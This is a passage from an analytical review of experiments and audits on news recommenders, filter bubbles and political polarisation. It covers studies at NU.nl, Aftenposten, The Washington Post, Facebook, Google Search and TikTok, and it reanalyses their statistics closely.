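Articles that score 0.5 or more count as familiar, and those that score 0.4 or less count as novel. If the bonus runs from 0 to 1, as the weights suggest, an article with a similarity of 0.2 is familiar with the full bonus (0.12 + 0.40 = 0.52) and novel with half of it (0.12 + 0.20 = 0.32). The articles in the familiar feed were therefore probably newer too, which may explain some of its appeal.

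Participants with the mostly familiar feed said they were already familiar with 71% of the articles, compared with 36% in the other group. The two groups rated their feeds about equally diverse, at 3.80 and 3.82 on a five-point scale. The table shows the average number of articles participants clicked.

| Feed in the second session | Clicks, first session | Clicks, second session |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly familiar | 5.85 | 5.51 |
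| Mostly novel | 5.75 | 4.06 |

Clicks fell by 0.34 in the first group and 1.69 in the second. Kasangu and colleagues call the difference between these falls "not significant", although its p-value is 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The first session is also a poor baseline. Everyone had to bookmark five articles before continuing, which probably explains why both groups averaged a little under six and individual counts varied little. In the second session the average for the novel feed was below five, so the minimum seems not to have applied.

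Comparing the groups in the second session alone avoids this problem. The published averages and standard deviations imply a gap of 1.45 clicks, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 3.0. The data are therefore consistent with either no preference for familiar articles or a large one.

### What 166 people can show

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists. For two groups of this size, the smallest difference that meets this standard is

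2.8 × standard deviation × √(1/81 + 1/85)

or about 0.44 standard deviations. (The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives the 80% chance.) The standard deviation of clicks was about 5, so the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of 2.2 clicks or more, 40% of the average for the familiar feed. If the true gap is 1.45 clicks, an experiment like this would miss it more than half the time. Detecting it reliably would take about 190 people per group.

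The gap between the two feeds allows an estimate of how strongly readers prefer familiar articles, which Microsoft's log has so far not provided. Suppose both feeds were equally long and the chance of a click depended only on an article's label. The familiar feed would get 2.3 times as many clicks as the other (70/30) if people clicked only familiar articles, and the same number if they had no preference. The actual ratio was 1.36, which under these assumptions would mean a familiar article was about 2.2 times as likely to get a click as a novel one. This would be a clear preference, but the estimate is very rough.

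People with the familiar feed rated their satisfaction with the articles they chose at 4.15 out of 5, and people with the novel feed at 4.34. The difference was not significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the familiar feed's advantage runs from about −0.44 to 0.06, so a noticeable benefit from familiarity is unlikely. These ratings don't cover the whole feed, though. A reader who finds three good articles in a mediocre feed can be as satisfied with them as a reader who finds six in a better one.

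The software also recorded how long people spent on the feed, but the paper gives no results for this. It reports that participants' interest in 12 news topics didn't change significantly over the 48 hours. That comparison pools both groups, so it can't show whether the two feeds affected people's interests differently.

### Variety within a reader's interests

The Dutch site NU.nl ran a much larger test of more varied recommendations. Its text-based recommender tended to offer narrow lists, and its editors wanted broader ones. For two weeks in January 2025, Verachtert and colleagues randomly divided the site's users into four equal groups and compared the usual recommendations with three broader versions.

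The simplest version took the best story from each topic in turn, so most lists of five covered five topics. The other two started with the reader's best matches, twice as many as the list needed, and repeatedly deleted the story most similar to the rest until the list was the right length. One measured similarity with BERT embeddings and the other with TF-IDF, which counts shared words and gives rarer ones more weight.

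| Version | Click-through rate |
|---|---|
| Usual recommendations | 11.61% |
| One story from each topic in turn | 10.74% |
| Near-duplicates removed, BERT | 11.91% |
| Near-duplicates removed, TF-IDF | 11.62% |

If the ten stories closest to a football fan's past clicks included seven reports on the same game, the BERT version would delete most of those reports and keep the other three stories. The list becomes more varied but stays within the reader's interests, because all ten stories resemble the reader's past clicks. To add this variety, the software sometimes replaces one of the five closest matches with a story ranked between sixth and tenth. The click-through rate rose anyway, so the five stories most like a reader's history are not necessarily the five the reader most wants.

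Taking a story from each topic lowered clicks because the site has only six topics, and a reader's fourth- to sixth-ranked topics were often irrelevant to them. So readers may want variety within the subjects they follow but ignore other subjects.

Readers may not notice this kind of variety. In a pop-up survey, 182 people who saw the BERT version rated its relevance at 3.69 out of 5, compared with 3.38 among 184 people who saw the usual list. They rated its variety slightly lower, at 3.48 compared with 3.67, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The survey is weaker evidence than the click data because it ran in a different week for each version and only about 1.5% of the people invited answered.

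Aftenposten's experiment added a personal score to a page that had none. Holzleitner and colleagues report that the click-through rate rose from 52.4% to 60.1%, mostly because personalisation helped people find stories sooner, so they scrolled past fewer. Over the month, subscribers with the personalised page saw 19.8 stories each, against 22.5 for the others, but opened almost the same number (11.9 and 11.8).

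The Oslo section, for example, ranked third among sections for stories seen on the ordinary page but only ninth for stories opened. On the personalised page it fell to eighth and tenth. The recommender mostly removed local stories that subscribers had been ignoring. A newspaper that thinks its subscribers ought to see local news might reasonably object, but the change in what they read was small.

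### Readers who can correct the recommender

A recommender guesses readers' interests from their clicks, and readers may disagree with the guess. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people can see and change the guess. The team had earlier simulated American readers from survey data, and those simulated readers got increasingly one-sided news.

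The researchers then recruited real people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, between September and December 2021. After tests of political knowledge and attention, 102 people remained, half of them in a control group. Participants first stated their position on 11 political issues, such as abortion and taxes, and how much each issue interested them. The recommender used these answers to choose from 35,000 of the articles collected for the simulation, rated as before from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). It showed one article at a time, which participants voted up, voted down or skipped. They continued until they had voted 30 times, which took about an hour.

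The control group could influence the recommender only by voting. The other group also had a page with two sliders for each issue. One showed the average political rating of the recommender's 200 top-ranked articles on that issue, and the other showed how many of the 200 were about it. Moving a slider reordered the articles immediately. These participants could open the page at any time, and the system took them there after every five articles and after three down-votes in a row.

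Liu and colleagues measured how extreme the 200 top-ranked articles were by averaging the distance of their ratings from zero, which gives a score from 0 to 2. They sorted participants into three equal groups by their starting score and compared changes over the session:

| Starting score | Sliders compared with control | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.28 more extreme | 0.034 |
| Medium | 0.31 less extreme | 0.023 |
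| High | 0.39 less extreme | 0.024 |

People with medium and high scores, about two-thirds of the total, used the sliders to get more moderate news, and their scores fell by 0.43 and 0.40. People who started with moderate news moved the other way, but their rise of 0.15 could easily be due to chance. This group's difference from the control group is significant only because the control group's score fell at the same time. None of the three p-values in the table is below the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers list to allow for multiple tests, and each comparison involves only about 34 people.

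The scale also limited which way people could move. The most liberal third began with an average rating of −1.9, near the left end of the scale, so nearly any change would have made their news more moderate. Liu and colleagues suggest that users may have a "sweet spot" of extremeness. The results fit that idea, but they would also fit if users disagreed with a recommender that had turned a few survey answers into a page of strongly partisan articles.

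The control group is a rare live check on the team's own simulation, which had led them to expect voting alone to make the news more extreme. The group's news did not become more extreme; its score fell by 0.08, which was not significant. Variety, measured as the entropy of the five political ratings and scaled from 0 to 1, did fall as the simulation had predicted, by 0.16 in the control group and 0.17 in the slider group.

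News can become more moderate and less varied at the same time. A list with its articles spread evenly across the five ratings scores 1.2 for extremeness and 1 for variety. If the reader shifts the list towards the centre, so that 80% of articles are rated 0 and 10% each are rated −1 and +1, extremeness drops to 0.2 and variety to 0.40. The sliders encouraged this, because a reader could ask for a particular average rating on an issue but not for a wide range of opinions.

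### Did the sliders make people aware of a filter bubble?

The survey by Liu and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that the sliders helped people to realise they were in a filter bubble. People with sliders agreed much more strongly than the control group that the study had taught them how news recommenders work, but only about as much that they had seen politically diverse articles. The clearest change in awareness came in the control group. After answering the question about diversity, its members saw a chart of the ratings of the articles they had read, and their agreement fell sharply when they answered it again. They seem to have learned something from the chart that they had not learned from an hour of reading.

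People who had the sliders also enjoyed the system less, perhaps because they found the extra page tiresome or asked for articles they then disliked.

Perhaps few readers would use such controls outside an experiment. In an experiment with 248 people, Moeller, Löcherbach and colleagues found that explicit settings made users of a news recommender feel more in control but no more satisfied, and that they seldom used the settings. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by repeatedly sending participants to the slider page, which a commercial news app would probably not do.

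### AI answers at The Washington Post

The Washington Post's trial ran from 1 October to 7 November 2024. The newspaper assigned 37,561 readers to one of two groups at their first search. One group of 26,639 got ordinary search results, and the other 10,922 also got an AI-written answer above them.

Lee and colleagues report that the AI answers gave readers both more in common and a wider range of topics. They sorted the newspaper's archive into 58 topics and defined "shared information" as the 14 topics that reached the most readers in the ordinary group. Consumption of shared information was 69% higher in the group with AI answers. The effective number of topics per reader (the equivalent in equally common topics) rose from 4.58 to 5.55. (This covers readers who opened or were shown at least two articles or answers.)

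Most of this increase depends on counting every answer displayed as equal to one opened article. An answer's topics are the average of the topics of the articles it cites. Suppose two readers each open the same two articles, both entirely about politics, and one reader also gets an AI answer that cites two articles on politics and one each on the economy, health and law. The effective number of topics is 2.05 for the reader who got the answer, even if they never looked at it, and 1 for the other reader.

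When Lee and colleagues counted only opened articles, the two groups had read almost equally widely:

| Measure | Ordinary search | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Topics per reader, articles and answers | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| Topics per reader, articles only | 4.58 | 4.61 |
| Shared information per reader, articles and answers | 0.676 | 1.144 |
| Shared information per reader, articles only | 0.676 | 0.685 |

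The AI answers supplied 98% of the increase in shared information. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in topics per reader among opened articles runs from −0.10 to 0.16. Unlike the experiment with 166 people, this trial was large enough to make the lack of a significant difference informative. If the answers made people choose a wider range of articles, the effect was very small. Their choice of topics shifted slightly, with the ten most popular topics falling from 40.7% to 38.1% of their reading.

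How much an answer should count is a matter of judgement. Answers were 42% of the items consumed by the group that got them, but only 6% of the words. Shared information rises by 35% if an answer counts as half an article, 69% if it counts as one, and 137% if it counts as two. The number of topics per reader rises by 0.61 with half weight and 1.19 with double weight, but by 4.22 when the researchers classify the text of the answers instead of averaging the cited articles. Every version shows an increase, but its size depends mostly on the method.

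It would also be wrong to ignore the answers completely, because many people evidently read them. Time on search pages rose by 58%, from 105 to 167 seconds per reader, and the share of searches followed directly by another search doubled to 22%. A reader can learn a fact from an answer and close the page, and a log of opened articles would not record it. But an answer appears whether or not the reader wants it, so displaying one counts as exposure in the terms used for recommenders. The trial shows that a publisher can broaden exposure without changing what people open.

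Lee and colleagues compared every pair of readers in each group and found more overlap between those who got AI answers. But they counted a pair as having no overlap if either person consumed nothing measurable, which happened less often when answers appeared automatically. Among pairs in which both people had consumed something, whether the group with AI answers had more or less overlap depended on how the researchers represented topics.

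The newspaper ran the trial, and Lee and colleagues received the data without the assignment code or the intended split between groups. The share of readers who got AI answers varied from day to day, and the groups differed slightly before their first search. The main results held when the researchers compared readers who had entered on the same day and, in separate checks, when they adjusted for earlier behaviour.

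The trial provides little evidence about recommendation from click history. A person who searches for "mortgage rates" has already chosen the subject, and the search engine looks for articles that match those words. A recommender has no such request and has to infer the reader's interests from past clicks. An AI answer to a query can add related topics, but testing such answers can't show whether a football fan would open a story about mortgages that appeared unprompted on the front page.

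### How strong is the wish for the familiar?

The trials' results conflict less than they appear to, because "familiar" can mean a subject the reader follows or a story that largely repeats another. NU.nl's readers clicked less when the site gave them subjects outside their interests, and more when it removed near-duplicates. In the experiment with bookmarks, people also clicked less when most of the feed was unlike what they had saved, although that result could be due to chance. These results do not contradict the evidence that readers change topic from one click to the next.

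Washington Post readers did not open a wider range of topics when answers showed them more topics. One explanation is that people's interests limit what they open, whatever they see. Another is that every article cited in an answer concerned the reader's query, so readers were never offered anything far from what they had asked for. The trial can't separate these explanations, but a trial of a recommender that inserted random stories could.

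People who could adjust the political recommender mostly didn't ask for more of what it had inferred they wanted, which is some evidence against the idea that readers push a recommender ever further in one direction. But the range of political ratings narrowed both for them and for people who could only vote. The votes and the recommender's response to them produced this narrowing together, and the experiment can't show how much came from each.

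An editor who values breadth might accept recommendations that readers tolerate but don't especially want. The NU.nl version with the lowest click-through rate still got 93% as many clicks per view as the usual recommendations, even though most of its lists of five covered five different topics. The longer-term effect on readers' habits is harder to predict, because the experiments lasted between an hour and 38 days. A reader who ignores economic news for two weeks might begin to open it after six months, or might stop visiting the site.

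## Political news: does similar subject matter mean similar opinions?

Similar subject matter does not necessarily mean similar opinions. Readers on Microsoft News tend to click on stories about familiar subjects, but they could be reading about those subjects from both sides. Researchers who measure political slant directly find that Democrats and Republicans in the United States read about much the same topics but in differently slanted articles. This difference seems to come mostly from readers' choices on Google Search, while on Facebook and TikTok much of it is already present in what the feed shows them.

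### One subject, two sides

The similarity scores that Tan and colleagues calculated don't record which side a story takes. Imagine a reader, Ana, who has read several articles criticising a plan for a border wall. Her next slate has three headlines:

- "Border wall is a waste of public money"
- "Border wall is worth every dollar"
- "Ten pasta dinners for busy weeknights"

Suppose both wall stories have a similarity of 0.8 to Ana's history and the pasta story has 0.2. Whether she opens the wall story she agrees with or the one she disagrees with, the clicked story scores 0.8 and the two unclicked stories average 0.5. The right-shift is 0.3 in both cases, so it can't distinguish a reader in an echo chamber from one who wants to hear the other side.

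The measure can also miss an echo chamber. Another reader, Ben, reads only conservative columns, on taxes, schools, policing and energy. A conservative column about the wall covers a new subject, so it may be no more similar to his history than anything else on the page. In that case, his click on it produces no right-shift, even though he never reads a liberal article.

Real embeddings probably capture some political slant, because the two sides use different words. The text-based recommender in the simulation of political readers learned to recognise those differences. Part of the right-shift could therefore come from readers preferring opinions they agree with, but finding out how much would require separate measures of topic and slant.

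### Topic and slant measured separately

Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) made both measurements in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*. Two experts rated the slant of 3,759 articles, and the researchers trained a language model on most of these ratings. The model then rated about a million political articles that the top 100 or so US outlets published in 2019. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the experts' on articles held back from training. The researchers combined the model's ratings with Facebook's counts of who clicked on each article.

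Their polarisation index is the average slant of the articles Republicans click, minus the average for Democrats, divided by the length of the slant scale:

P = (S_R − S_D) / 5

A value of 0 means both groups read news with the same average slant, and 1 means each reads only the most extreme articles on its own side. The researchers then replaced each article's slant with the average for its outlet or its topic and recalculated the index.

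| Slant given to each article | Polarisation index |
|---|---|
| Its own | 0.16 |
| The average for its outlet | 0.10 |
| The average for its topic | 0.01 |

An index of 0.16 is a gap of 0.78 points on the five-point scale, or 89% of the distance between the average *New York Times* article and the average Fox News article. But the two parties read about almost the same mix of topics. Registered Democrats made between 21% and 26% of the clicks on every topic except political scandals.

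This is good evidence that topical similarity is a poor measure of agreement, at least when articles are sorted into 26 broad topics. A title embedding is more detailed and may capture more of an article's slant. In the same data, "illegal" and "socialism" were among the title words that best predicted a right-leaning article, and "climate" and "women" were among those that best predicted a left-leaning one.

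Most of the older research assigned every article the slant of its publisher, but Braghieri and colleagues estimate that 70% of the variation in slant is between articles from the same outlet. If a Democrat mostly sees a newspaper's liberal columnists and a Republican mostly sees its conservative ones, an outlet-level measure would count their reading as the same.

### Home pages, search engines and social media in 2013

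*Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption* (Flaxman, Goel and Rao, 2016) is the best-known study to use outlets. It analysed the browsing of 50,383 Americans from March to May 2013, recorded by a Microsoft add-on for Internet Explorer. They had all read at least ten political news articles and two opinion pieces in that time. They were only 4% of the 1.2 million people in the original data, so the results describe keen news readers.

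The researchers gave each outlet a "conservative share", an estimate of the fraction of its readers who had voted Republican in the last presidential election. It was 0.31 for the *New York Times* and 0.59 for Fox News. Each person's score is the typical share of the outlets they read, and segregation is the typical distance between the scores of two randomly chosen people. The researchers calculated it separately for each way of reaching a story:

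| Route to the story | Segregation, news | Segregation, opinion | Share of news reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.4% |
| The outlet's own site | 0.11 | 0.13 | 79% |
| Social media | 0.12 | 0.17 | 6% |
| Search engine | 0.12 | 0.20 | 14% |

Social media and search were associated with more segregation, especially for opinion pieces, which were only 6% of the reading. Google News, the closest of the four channels to a news recommender, had the lowest segregation for news, although few people used it. Even the highest figure, 0.20, is about the distance between Fox News and the liberal site Daily Kos, which have real political differences but are both within the mainstream.

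Social media and search were also associated with slightly more reading from the other side. The gap between readers and their reading from the other side can rise together, as an invented example shows. Two people each read only their favourite site, and the sites have conservative shares of 0.40 and 0.50, so the readers are 0.10 apart. On social media, one of them reads three articles from an outlet at 0.30 and one from an outlet at 0.60, while the other reads one from the first outlet and three from the second. Their averages are now 0.375 and 0.525, which are 0.15 apart, but a quarter of what each person reads there comes from the other side.

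Most of the isolation that Flaxman and colleagues found was unrelated to recommendations. In their data, 78% of people got most of their news from a single publication. For people who weren't centrists, less than 5% of the articles they read from partisan outlets came from the opposing side.

Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged that outlet scores would misclassify a person who reads liberal articles on a conservative site, but suspected that this was uncommon. Later evidence suggests that it is uncommon when people start from a newspaper's home page, but not when they come from social media. Braghieri and colleagues used browsing records from late 2019 for 1,613 registered Republicans and Democrats. When people started from an outlet's home page, the articles that Republicans and Democrats read differed by 0.50 slant points overall, but by only 0.01 within the same outlet. When people came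 from social media, the gap was 0.52 overall and 0.12 within outlets, though the latter is only weakly significant. The 2013 figures for social media are therefore probably too low.

The two studies found different results for search, which had the highest segregation in 2013 but a party gap of only 0.10 points in 2019, a fifth of the gap for social media. One reason may be that segregation covers any difference in the outlets people read, even one unrelated to their politics. Flaxman and colleagues estimated an outlet's conservative share from the counties where its readers lived, so the *Fort Worth Star-Telegram* counted as right-leaning. People who search for local news in Texas and California may therefore look politically segregated when they are just reading about where they live.

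### What Google showed people and what they chose

None of this browsing data includes the links that people saw but didn't open. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) collected those too, in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*. Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the Google results they saw. It saved 105,327 pages from 276 people around the 2018 US elections and 227,659 pages from 459 people in 2020. The researchers also recorded which results people followed and which other sites they visited.

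Each news site has a score from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. The table shows the difference in this score between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News sites in the search results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News sites followed from the results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news sites visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

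Google showed both groups fairly similar sources. In 2020, the gap was about the same as the one between the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. People's searches and characteristics such as age explained much of this gap, and the gap was larger in what people chose to follow. Robertson and colleagues conclude that partisan reading comes mainly from users' choices, not Google's ranking.

The last row of the table supports this conclusion less than it seems to, because it includes every news site people visited, and some of those visits will have started from a Facebook feed that software had arranged. The comparison between results shown and results followed is better evidence, particularly for 2020. In 2018 the researchers took the followed results from people's Google histories, which went back to before the extension was installed, so the two rows for that year cover different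 periods.

In the 2020 rows, the gap in what people followed is still more than twice as large as the gap in what they saw. But after adjusting for the words in people's searches, Robertson and colleagues found that strong Republicans followed more right-leaning sources than independents did, while strong Democrats did not differ consistently from independents.

The researchers scored sites rather than articles, which could hide differences between articles from the same outlet. This probably matters little for search, because Braghieri and colleagues found almost no party gap within outlets among people who arrived from search engines.

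Search is also a limited guide to recommenders, because people who search choose the subject themselves and often use one side's wording.

### The dispute over Facebook's feed in 2020

Facebook's feed is closer to a recommender, because it shows people stories they haven't asked for. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, studied aggregated data on 208 million US users during the 2020 election. They compared the political news available to people from their friends, pages and groups; the news that appeared in their feeds after Facebook's software ranked it; and the news they engaged with. Ideological segregation was high and rose at each stage. They also found a large set of sources with an almost entirely conservative audience, with no equivalent among liberals.

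The filter-bubble theory predicts the rise in segregation between the news available and the news in the feed, but that rise depends on how the researchers counted links. Segregation rose after ranking when they grouped links by web domain, such as youtube.com, but there was no overall rise when they counted each link separately. Solomon Messing, a former Facebook researcher who had co-written an earlier study of the feed, pointed this out in *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), an exchange of letters in the journal *Science*.

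The segregation index is the average conservative share of the audience for what conservatives see, minus the same average for what liberals see. Grouping links by domain can produce a rise in this index. Suppose, for example, that half the links available to liberals are left-wing YouTube videos and half are articles on left-wing sites, while conservatives have the right-wing equivalents.

- **Counted by link**, the two groups have nothing in common, so segregation is 1, the maximum.
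- **Counted by domain**, both groups get half their links from YouTube, whose audience is evenly split. The averages are 0.75 for conservatives and 0.25 for liberals, so segregation is 0.5.

Now suppose that the ranking drops four-fifths of the YouTube links for everybody. Segregation measured by domain rises to 0.83, because the site the two groups share makes up less of what each sees. Segregation measured by link is still 1, because neither group saw the other's videos even before the change. The ranking hasn't separated the groups any further.

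In a longer post, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, Messing suggests that something like this may have happened. He thinks links to sites with mixed content may rank lower than others, perhaps because Facebook's own videos load faster than YouTube's. Nobody has confirmed this explanation. But the preference for counting links is hard to dispute, and González-Bailón and colleagues had already warned that grouping by domain understates segregation.

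In their reply to Messing, González-Bailón and Lazer argue that the overall average hides effects of ranking. When they counted by link, segregation rose after ranking for content that users and pages had shared, but fell sharply for content from Facebook groups. They also report a rise among people with a strong interest in politics. A different measure, of how far audiences cluster at the two extremes, rose after ranking whether they counted links or domains.

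The two sides also disagree about an experiment with about 23,000 users, which compared Facebook's ranked feed with a reverse-chronological one. Messing notes that the ranked feed contained less political content from like-minded sources than the chronological one. González-Bailón and Lazer respond that ranking increased exposure to like-minded posts in general, and that the experiment was not designed to measure segregation across the whole platform.

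On the evidence in this exchange, Facebook's ranking did not increase segregation overall in 2020, but it did for content from friends and pages. That increase is more relevant to news recommenders than the decrease for content from groups, because news sites don't have groups. Neither side disputes the larger finding that the news available to liberals and conservatives was already highly segregated before Facebook ranked it.

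Braghieri and colleagues reach a compatible result for 2019 using a measure of slant. If users had clicked at random on the articles in their feeds, the polarisation index for clicks would have been only 17% lower. This is nearly the opposite of the pattern on Google Search, where people's choices widened a small gap.

Facebook's software isn't necessarily responsible for the 83%, because people choose their friends and the pages they follow, and friends tend to share political views. Using data on friendships and what people share, Braghieri and colleagues estimate that a feed containing only friends' posts, with no ranking, would still have at least 60% of the observed polarisation in exposure, though they describe this as a rough calculation. Ranking, followed pages and everything else would explain the remaining 40% at most.

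### Experiments that select news by political orientation

One-sided news matters most if it changes what people think. *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test* (Ludwig, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly identical experiments with 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States. A working recommender chose articles for each reader, partly based on the reader's politics. Every article was about migration and came from one of 39 German or 45 American outlets. The researchers removed the names of outlets and authors.

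1. In a preliminary survey, other people rated short extracts from the articles. The researchers sorted these people into left, centre, right and politically uninterested, which showed them what each group liked.
2. In the main experiment, they sorted participants in the same way and randomly assigned them to one of three conditions.
3. Participants saw six headlines with opening lines, chose one article to read, and got a new set of six. They did this for five rounds.
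4. Afterwards they answered 12 questions about immigration and rated how warmly they felt towards political parties.

The "similar" recommender offered a mix of articles the participant's own group had liked and articles like those the participant had already picked. The "balanced" recommender took half of its articles from those other groups had liked. The control group got random articles.

In both countries, people with the similar recommender ended up with views on immigration further from the neutral midpoint than people with random articles. The researchers call this ideological polarisation, and they report that it affected only political moderates. The published regressions imply these effects, where e is how far a person's politics are from the centre, from 1 (centre) to 6 (extreme):

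- Germany: 0.17 − 0.04 × e
- United States: 0.17 − 0.03 × e

For a centrist, the effect is 0.13 in Germany and 0.14 in the United States, about 0.19 standard deviations in both. For somebody at 5 on the scale, it is practically zero. The effect is small, but so was the exposure, at five articles in one sitting. The decline in the effect as views become more extreme wasn't statistically significant in either country, so the experiments don't establish that moderates react more than people with extreme views.

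The similar recommender had no significant effect on affective polarisation, which is the difference between how warmly a person feels towards their favourite party and towards the others. The balanced recommender reduced it in Germany, by about 5.5 points on a 100-point scale for a centrist, but the reduction shrank for people further from the centre and eventually became an increase. The balanced recommender had no significant effect in the United States.

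Left-wing Germans with the similar recommender read an average of 2.84 articles out of five that their own group had liked, compared with 2.82 with the balanced recommender and 1.22 with random articles. Most other groups showed the same pattern, which means that people offered a mixture mostly picked the articles their own side liked. Only right-wing participants read clearly more of these articles with the similar recommender. In the United States, they read 4.84, compared with 2.04 with the balanced one. Since most people read about as many articles their side liked under both recommenders, it is puzzling that only the similar one affected views on immigration. The articles may have differed in ways this count misses, since an article that left-wing readers like need not be left-wing.

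The experiments cover one contentious topic and one short session, and participants did not see outlet names. Ludwig and colleagues suggest that daily use over a long period could have larger effects. The effects could also fade within days, but the researchers didn't follow up with participants.

Other experiments also have mixed results. Ludwig and colleagues cite two from Germany that found little difference between political messages chosen by an algorithm and those chosen at random. In a third experiment, videos that YouTube picked according to people's preferences increased affective polarisation. A large field experiment on Facebook, published in 2021, found that seeing news from the opposing side reduced hostility towards the other party, and that Facebook's algorithm limited how much of this news people saw. During the 2020 election, by contrast, removing the algorithm from people's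 feeds didn't change their polarisation. Ludwig and colleagues point out that the feeds without it contained more hate speech and untrustworthy news, which could have cancelled out a benefit.

### TikTok's feed and one-sided politics

The strongest recent evidence that personalised selection can produce a one-sided supply of political content comes from TikTok. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, created 68 simulated US accounts, most of which ran in September 2025. A language model decided whether each video matched the account's assigned topic and opinion. Accounts watched matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, and usually skipped the others after a second or two.

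One set of 32 accounts first watched 25 videos on a single contentious topic, then spent up to an hour a day on the main feed for 15 days, where they also watched any cooking videos that appeared. Over the 15 days, the eight accounts assigned to each topic saw very different amounts of it:

| Topic | Videos on the topic |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat-earth theory | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
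| Climate change | 6 |

Cooking videos came to dominate the feeds of the accounts interested in climate change, vaccines and the flat earth. In the politics accounts, 60–80% of the feed was usually political, and nearly all the political videos were on the side the account had been set up to favour. Right-wing and left-wing accounts got about equal treatment. Their feeds were one-sided almost from the start, so they didn't become more one-sided as the days passed.

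This fits the strict definition of a filter bubble. The accounts watched and liked different videos, and TikTok then showed them opposite politics. The Google News test, which used robots that clicked at random, couldn't have detected such an effect because the robots had no preferences for the site to learn.

The audit is weaker evidence about how many people are in such a bubble. The simulated accounts show what TikTok offers a partisan who likes and bookmarks every video they agree with and skips everything else, and few viewers are that consistent. For the YouTube robots that started from real people's viewing histories, recommendations were, on average, less partisan than what those people went on to watch.

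Pecher and colleagues also tested four accounts that watched and liked political videos from both sides. Over nine days in January 2026, the left-leaning share of the political videos these accounts were shown rose from about 85% to 90%. Four accounts are very few, and the researchers note that events in the United States at the time may have made left-leaning videos more popular. They also cite audits from the 2024 presidential election that reached other conclusions, including one that found TikTok pushed even left-leaning accounts towards right-wing videos.

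A video feed resembles a news recommender in its basic cycle, since both learn from past behaviour and use it to choose what comes next. But there are several differences that probably make narrowing by viewpoint easier on TikTok:

- **Signals.** TikTok plays one video at a time and learns something from each, including how long a person watches. A news site learns mainly from clicks on headlines, and a click on an opposing view looks the same as a click on an agreeable one.
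- **Supply.** TikTok can choose from an enormous number of videos by partisans of every kind. A newspaper's recommender chooses from what the newspaper publishes, which usually covers a limited range of opinions.
- **Editors.** At Aftenposten and NU.nl, editors fill the top positions and software arranges only part of the page. On TikTok's main feed, the recommender chooses nearly everything.

The comparison is closer for an aggregator that carries hundreds of partisan outlets and ranks them mainly by each reader's reactions. Even then, readers might not choose the most partisan recommendations. When Liu and colleagues let people adjust a political recommender, most moved it towards the centre, but this narrowed the range of views they saw.
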